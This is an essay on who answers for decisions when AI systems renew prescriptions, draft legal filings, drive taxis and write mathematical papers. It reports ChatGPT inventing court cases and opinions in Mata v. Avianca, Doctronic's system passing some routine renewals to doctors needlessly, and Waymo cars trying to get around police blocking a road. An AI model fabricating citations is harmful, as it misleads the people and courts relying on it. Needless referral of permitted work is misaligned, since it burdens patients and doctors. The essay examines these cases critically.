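| | Before the patient can get the drug | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, phase 1 | A doctor reviews every renewal | – |
| Doctronic, phase 2 | No review | Doctors check 10% of cases |
| Doctronic, phase 3 | No review | Doctors check a random sample |
| Nolla, first 100 patients | Two doctors review every prescription | – |
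| Nolla, up to 500 patients | No review | A doctor reviews every case, at least weekly |
| Nolla, final stage | No review | Doctors check 10% a month, and every escalation or side effect |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic was still in its first phase in August 2026, seven months into the programme. So Utah had authorised the system to prescribe without a doctor's prior approval, but the system had not yet qualified to do so.

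Other states have been limiting the clinical decisions that AI systems may make alone, according to the lawyers Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026). Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* describes a bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, that would instead let AI systems prescribe drugs in any state that authorised it.

In 2018, the FDA authorised an AI system, now sold as LumineticsCore, that examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. It tells staff at an ordinary clinic whether to send the patient to an eye specialist, and no doctor has to interpret the picture first. Its maker accepted liability for the system's errors and took out malpractice insurance.

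### What the Utah results show

Doctronic said in January that its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the first five months in Utah, however, the system recommended renewing about 72 of every 100 requests and passed the other 28 to a doctor. The doctors who reviewed the 72 agreed with about 66 and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the system, which left about two renewals that neither doctor approved. Doctors thought the system had been too cautious in about nine of the 28 cases it passed to them.

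These figures make the system look slightly better than it is, because a second doctor seems to have reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. Another doctor might also have questioned some that the first approved. Still, according to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another.

Agreement between the system and the reviewers also does not show that the system is safe. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its system had gathered. If a patient did not know that her kidneys were failing, the system and the doctor could make the same mistake. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, but the state had no robust evidence of benefits either.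 The state has since started an independent evaluation.

Under the current rules, each group of drugs can move to the second phase, with state approval, after doctors have reviewed 250 renewals in that group. Even if the doctors found no errors in all 250, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence), or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. Checking 10% of later cases would quickly reveal an error rate that high, but it could miss a rarer fault for a long time. If the system got one renewal in 1,000 wrong, doctors who checked 1,000 out of 10,000 renewals would have a 37% chance of seeing none of the roughly ten errors.

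### Whose name is on the prescription

In Utah, a doctor's name appears on every prescription handled by Doctronic's AI system, even when no doctor has seen it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed doctor approves each one directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". The company must also insure itself against the system's mistakes or set money aside for them. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and running the system, and patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have.

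Doctronic's own terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited any claim to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for prescription renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The state now forbids companies in its programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

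Courts may still have to decide who pays. Michelle Mello, who led the review of malpractice studies, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* it is unclear whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. She says courts haven't settled this, mostly because nobody has asked them to. She considers most of the drugs in the Utah programme low-risk but worries that people will agree to one use of AI and soon find they have accepted many more.

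Doctors' organisations want human oversight to be more than nominal. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and in April it called for the programme's immediate suspension. The American College of Physicians objects to any renewal without a doctor's review at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wants oversight to be "substantive, not symbolic", and wants medical boards to require records of when doctors overrule the system. It fears that doctors under pressure to work quickly will approve whatever the system recommends, and will remain liable while the companies avoid liability.

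These are good objections to the later phases, but they make ordinary renewals sound more careful than they are. According to the state's memorandum, a doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The state also acknowledges in the memorandum that these comparisons have limits. A pharmacist may know the patient and can see if she looks ill, and a full medical record matters most in long-term illness.

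In the first phase, a doctor's signature adds some checking, since doctors questioned about one in eleven of the renewals the system recommended. In the later phases, it adds almost none for the individual patient, because the doctor has usually never seen that patient's case. The pharmacist may be the better check, since she handles every prescription and can send any of them back to a doctor.

For routine renewals, this may be enough. Most people who take the same blood pressure tablet every day want the right tablet on time. The state cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. If the independent evaluation shows that the system is at least as safe as the usual process, the motive argument gives no reason to keep a doctor involved. The blame argument is a reason to make sure that the company and a named doctor will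 meet any patient the system has harmed, but it doesn't require the doctor to sign each renewal.

### Lawyers and invented cases

A lawyer who files a document in an American federal court must sign it to certify that she has made reasonable inquiries and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, shows that a lawyer can sign after checking very little.

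Roberto Mata sued an airline, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find precedents, and it invented several. Another, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing that cited them without reading any of the cases. When the airline could not find the cases and the judge demanded copies, the lawyers submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made the lawyers write to the real judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the false opinions. He suggested that he would have seen the matter quite differently if they had admitted the truth when the airline first raised the problem.

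The punishments have since become harsher. In September 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The lawyers on the other side had not noticed, so the court refused to make him pay their costs. Two months earlier, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations and publicly reprimanded them. She thought the many earlier cases showed that fines and embarrassment were not deterring people. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 such cases from around the world, many involving people who represented themselves.

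This is a problem for the motive argument, because lawyers have valuable licences and reputations to protect, and some still did not spend five minutes looking up a case. But nobody has counted the lawyers who did check because they had read about *Mata*, so the cases don't show that sanctions have failed. Some lawyers also did not know about the risk. Schwartz said he had not realised ChatGPT could make cases up, so a warning would have helped him more than the threat of a larger fine.

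Software could do better than a frightened lawyer at checking that cited cases exist. A court's filing system could look up every citation automatically and reject any document that cites a nonexistent case. Checking that a real case supports the lawyer's argument would be harder to automate, though AI systems may become good at that too.

The signature in *Mata* was still useful after the checking had failed. The judge could summon the people who had signed and ask them, under oath, what they had done. The client could find out who had damaged his case. If an AI system had filed the document on its own, somebody would first have had to identify the company or person that had deployed it.

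### Whether people are owed a human decision

Judges have made similar mistakes. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that they had issued under their names without properly reviewing them. The rulings contained serious errors, such as quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. The judges later told a senator that an intern in one judge's office and a law clerk in the other's had used AI tools, and that the drafts had been published before the usual checks.

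Most people would find this more disturbing than a false citation in a lawyer's brief, and the danger of errors is only part of the reason. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that judges and doctors owe people a human decision about the most serious matters even if an AI system would always reach the same conclusion. Her argument is roughly this:

1. People are entitled to recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to someone simply for being a person.
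2. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires a moral agent to endorse the decision for that person, understanding what it will mean for them.
3. An AI system cannot do this, because it is not self-conscious and does not share human vulnerability.
4. Therefore, handing such a decision to an AI system fails to respect the person, even if the decision is correct.

She adds that people who hand over their decisions lose something too. A judge who sentences people under a harsh law is repeatedly reminded that the law might be wrong, and loses that reminder if a system does the sentencing. Susienka mentions Americans who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required people to help return those who had escaped from slavery. A system that accurately predicted what the Act required would have sent the escaped people back.

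A man given a life sentence by a machine may still feel that nobody has judged him, even after learning that nine experienced judges have read the file and would all have given him the same sentence. The argument explains this feeling, which doubts about the machine's accuracy cannot. A criminal sentence also expresses condemnation, and it is hard to see how a machine could condemn anyone if it has no attitude towards what he did. Such a machine could only calculate how long other people would want him to stay in prison.

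Some of Susienka's other claims are weaker. She objects that an AI system treats people as instances of a type, and says that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. But a doctor who recommends surgery because 80% of similar patients recovered is using probability to help her patient, and it would be irresponsible not to. Judges also compare defendants with other offenders, partly to treat them equally.

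Human decision-makers also often fail to give people the attention Susienka has in mind. A judge with 60 cases may spend four minutes on each. So if people have a right to a human decision, it must include a right to the decision-maker's attention, which would cost a great deal of money. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that someone who has suffered from biased judges might reasonably prefer a machine. She wants the public to decide which decisions are important enough to protect.

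She doubts that a human signature would solve the problem. An official who is supposed to approve or override an AI system's recommendation may be reluctant to intervene, and may become one of the "moral crumple zones" that Elish described. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime, was meant to be one source of information among several, but Susienka writes that courts have often relied on it alone. Courts could reduce this risk by having judges write down a provisional sentence and their reasons before they see the program's recommendation, which might then help them catch mistakes without replacing their judgement.

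Judging is the clearest example of a role for which greater accuracy would not be enough, because the legal system mainly requires judges to answer for their decisions. They have to give reasons in public, and a higher court can overturn them. The law does not rely on fear to make them careful. People generally can't sue an American judge for a wrong decision, however much harm it does, and federal judges normally keep their jobs for life, so that they can decide without worrying about revenge. If the motive argument fully explained why people can be trusted, judges would be among the last people anyone should trust with a serious decision.

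Much government work is more routine. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe a bargain in which officials give up most of their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. Responsibility passes up to elected politicians. They argue that an AI system can fit into this arrangement if the lines of human responsibility stay clear and the officials who use the system can verify that it works properly. If the use of AI leaves no person clearly responsible, they blame whoever designed the arrangement.

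They also see a danger in having the same AI system process every application for disability benefits. Officials have different consciences, so one may question an instruction that others would follow. With a single system, nobody might be left to notice that a lawful rule was producing cruel results. Having a thousand clerks sign the decisions would not help much if they signed whatever the system recommended.

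### Driving

A driverless car cannot lose a licence or go to prison, so driving is a good test of the motive argument. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

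This is Waymo's own analysis, and the result depends on which human drivers the company counts as comparable. The human average includes people who are drunk or asleep, so a sober, careful driver would compare better. Deaths are harder to judge than injuries because there are too few for a reliable comparison. Americans have roughly one road death for every 80 million miles they drive, so one would expect only three or four in 270 million miles. But only very large errors could turn an 82% reduction in injury crashes into an increase, so the cars appear to be much safer than human drivers even though they aren't afraid of anything.

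On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide for the second time that year, but a week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix, as Carscoops (November 2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

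The ban is consistent with the crash figures. An average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of what a car will do when police officers block the road, because that hardly ever happens. A person who drove around a police roadblock would be in serious trouble even if she had never had an accident. A fault in one Waymo car is probably in all of them, so California had reason to treat a few incidents as a warning about the whole fleet.

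The state could stop Waymo even though no driver feared dismissal. In one way, this sanction is stronger than any that drivers face, because it took every Waymo car off the freeways at once. Waymo loses money until it satisfies the regulator, so the company and its staff have the motive to be careful, and they can change how the cars drive.

Companies with a lot to lose can also respond to the threat by hiding what happened, as the frightened doctor might. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and said one reason was that the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to submitting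 a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Regulators therefore need access to the cars' own records.

Putting a person in the driving seat can make responsibility look clearer without making the car safer. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and take over, but she had been looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the self-driving system was in control. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, but prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver was clearly at fault, but people are bad at watching a machine when they almost never have to intervene, so Uber had relied on a check that was likely to fail.

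Answering to people is a small part of a taxi driver's job. Passengers want to arrive safely, and few want the driver to explain why he changed lanes. If a driverless car kills somebody, the family will want an explanation, but it can come from the company, which has the recordings. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had no way to ticket a car without a driver. Since July 2026, state law has allowed officers to send a notice to the manufacturer instead.

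Driving is therefore the easiest of the four roles to hand over to AI, because reliability matters most, outsiders can measure it, and a regulator can stop the fleet. If driverless cars do prevent most injuries, requiring a responsible human in every car would mean accepting more injuries so that there is someone to blame.

### Why journals do not accept AI authors

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT was released, several scientific papers listed it as an author. Publishers quickly ruled this out. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Medical journals made a similar rule. They already required every author to have contributed substantially, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. Editors think an AI system cannot approve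 a paper or answer for it, even if it did much of the research and all of the writing.

AI systems can now do far more of the research than they could when the journals made these rules. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) considers systems that can perform research independently and still defends the rule, arguing that nobody can hold such a system morally responsible for its contribution. Pennock also rejects calling the systems scientists. On this view, scientists who use them must supervise them carefully, disclose what the systems did, and answer questions about the research from other scientists and the public.

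The last duty may be hard to fulfil. Suppose an AI system gives a mathematician a 40-page proof that she cannot fully follow. When a colleague asks why the fourth step is valid, she has to ask the system. She can answer for her decision to publish the proof, but not for the proof itself. The rule works well only if it stops people from signing work they do not understand.

Journals don't always require every author to be able to answer for the whole paper. Some papers list authors who died before publication, although those authors, unlike an AI system, were once able to answer for their work. In 2015, physicists at the European laboratory CERN published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors, none of whom could have checked all of it alone. Readers trust such papers because a lasting organisation takes responsibility for them and will publish a correction if one is needed.

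Of the two largest American AI companies, OpenAI signs its mathematical papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). Both practices conflict with the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI could do this because it controls what it publishes and still exists when somebody finds a mistake. A named mathematician might have done the same, or might have been reluctant to admit that her proof was wrong.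 The model might have found the error, but it had no power to withdraw the manuscripts.

Naming Claude as the author tells readers where the mathematics came from. Claude might also explain a difficult step better than any Anthropic employee could. But if a reader showed a new copy of Claude that the proof was wrong, nothing would happen to the paper until someone at Anthropic acted. The byline therefore misleads readers about who will answer for the paper, even though it correctly identifies who did the work. A paper could describe Claude's contribution in full and separately name the people or company responsible for corrections.

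### What a signature adds to a proof

A human signature on each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would have meant little unless somebody had checked the manuscript. If a mathematician needed a week for each one, checking them all would take about 14 years. A company could ask 50 employees to sign 14 or 15 each without reading them properly. That would satisfy a rule that every paper needs a human author, but it would catch almost no errors.

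Mathematicians have a better check for some papers. They can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then verifies that each step follows from the ones before. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the OpenAI manuscripts came with computer-checkable code. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or what they had to lose. If the reason for involving people is that fear of consequences makes them careful, this is the strongest case for doing without them, because the check is more reliable than a frightened expert. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says in ordinary language. That is much less work than checking the whole proof, and a mathematician's signature would be most useful there.

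Other sciences have nothing like Lean. If an AI system writes that it gave a drug to 40 mice, no program can verify from the text that the mice existed. Readers have to trust somebody who ran the laboratory, and by signing the paper that person vouches for facts that only a few people could know.

Disclosure of AI use is still inconsistent. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 152 new preprints, covering one week and two areas of mathematics. Of these, 53 (35%) reported using AI for the mathematics itself, 8 reported using it only for things like language or figures, and 6 stated that no AI had been used. The other 85 (56%) did not mention the subject. The sample is small, and De Bie suspects that the true share of AI use is higher. He wrote to every paper's authors and had received 33 replies when he reported the results. Several authors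 said they would add a statement. Springer told the board of a journal he serves that it would require statements for all new submissions by the end of the year.

### Less credit than blame

An author who admits to using AI can lose credit and still be blamed, which is one reason to stay silent. The University of Oxford's *Tackling the ethical dilemma of responsibility in Large Language Models* describes a paper by Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues that calls this a credit–blame asymmetry. People who use a language model cannot take full credit for good results, but others can still hold them responsible if they use it to spread misinformation or fail to check its output.

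Credit and blame depend on different things. A mathematician deserves credit for a proof only if she contributed something that helps explain why it succeeded, such as an idea or years of work, but carelessness is enough to make her deserve blame for publishing a false one. If she typed one sentence into an AI system and posted the resulting proof unread, she did very little to make it correct, but what she did was enough to put a false proof in front of her colleagues. Similarly, an editor who forgets to check a reporter's story gets little praise if it is right and a good deal of blame if it is wrong.

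The asymmetry between credit and blame varies from case to case. A mathematician who found the right question, rejected five bad approaches that the system suggested and noticed a gap in the sixth deserves much more credit than one who only ran the system. A person can also deserve less blame. If a system has been right 100,000 times and no reasonable check would have revealed its next mistake, the person who relied on it was not careless.

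Sven Nyholm and John Danaher, who helped write the paper, call one result an "achievement gap", in which useful work gets done but people get less satisfaction and recognition from it. This could also make it harder to find good people to sign. A doctor whose name goes on thousands of automatic prescription renewals gets no thanks when they are right, because patients know a machine did the work, but her name is also on any that kills somebody. People with other options might refuse the job and leave it to those who need the money.
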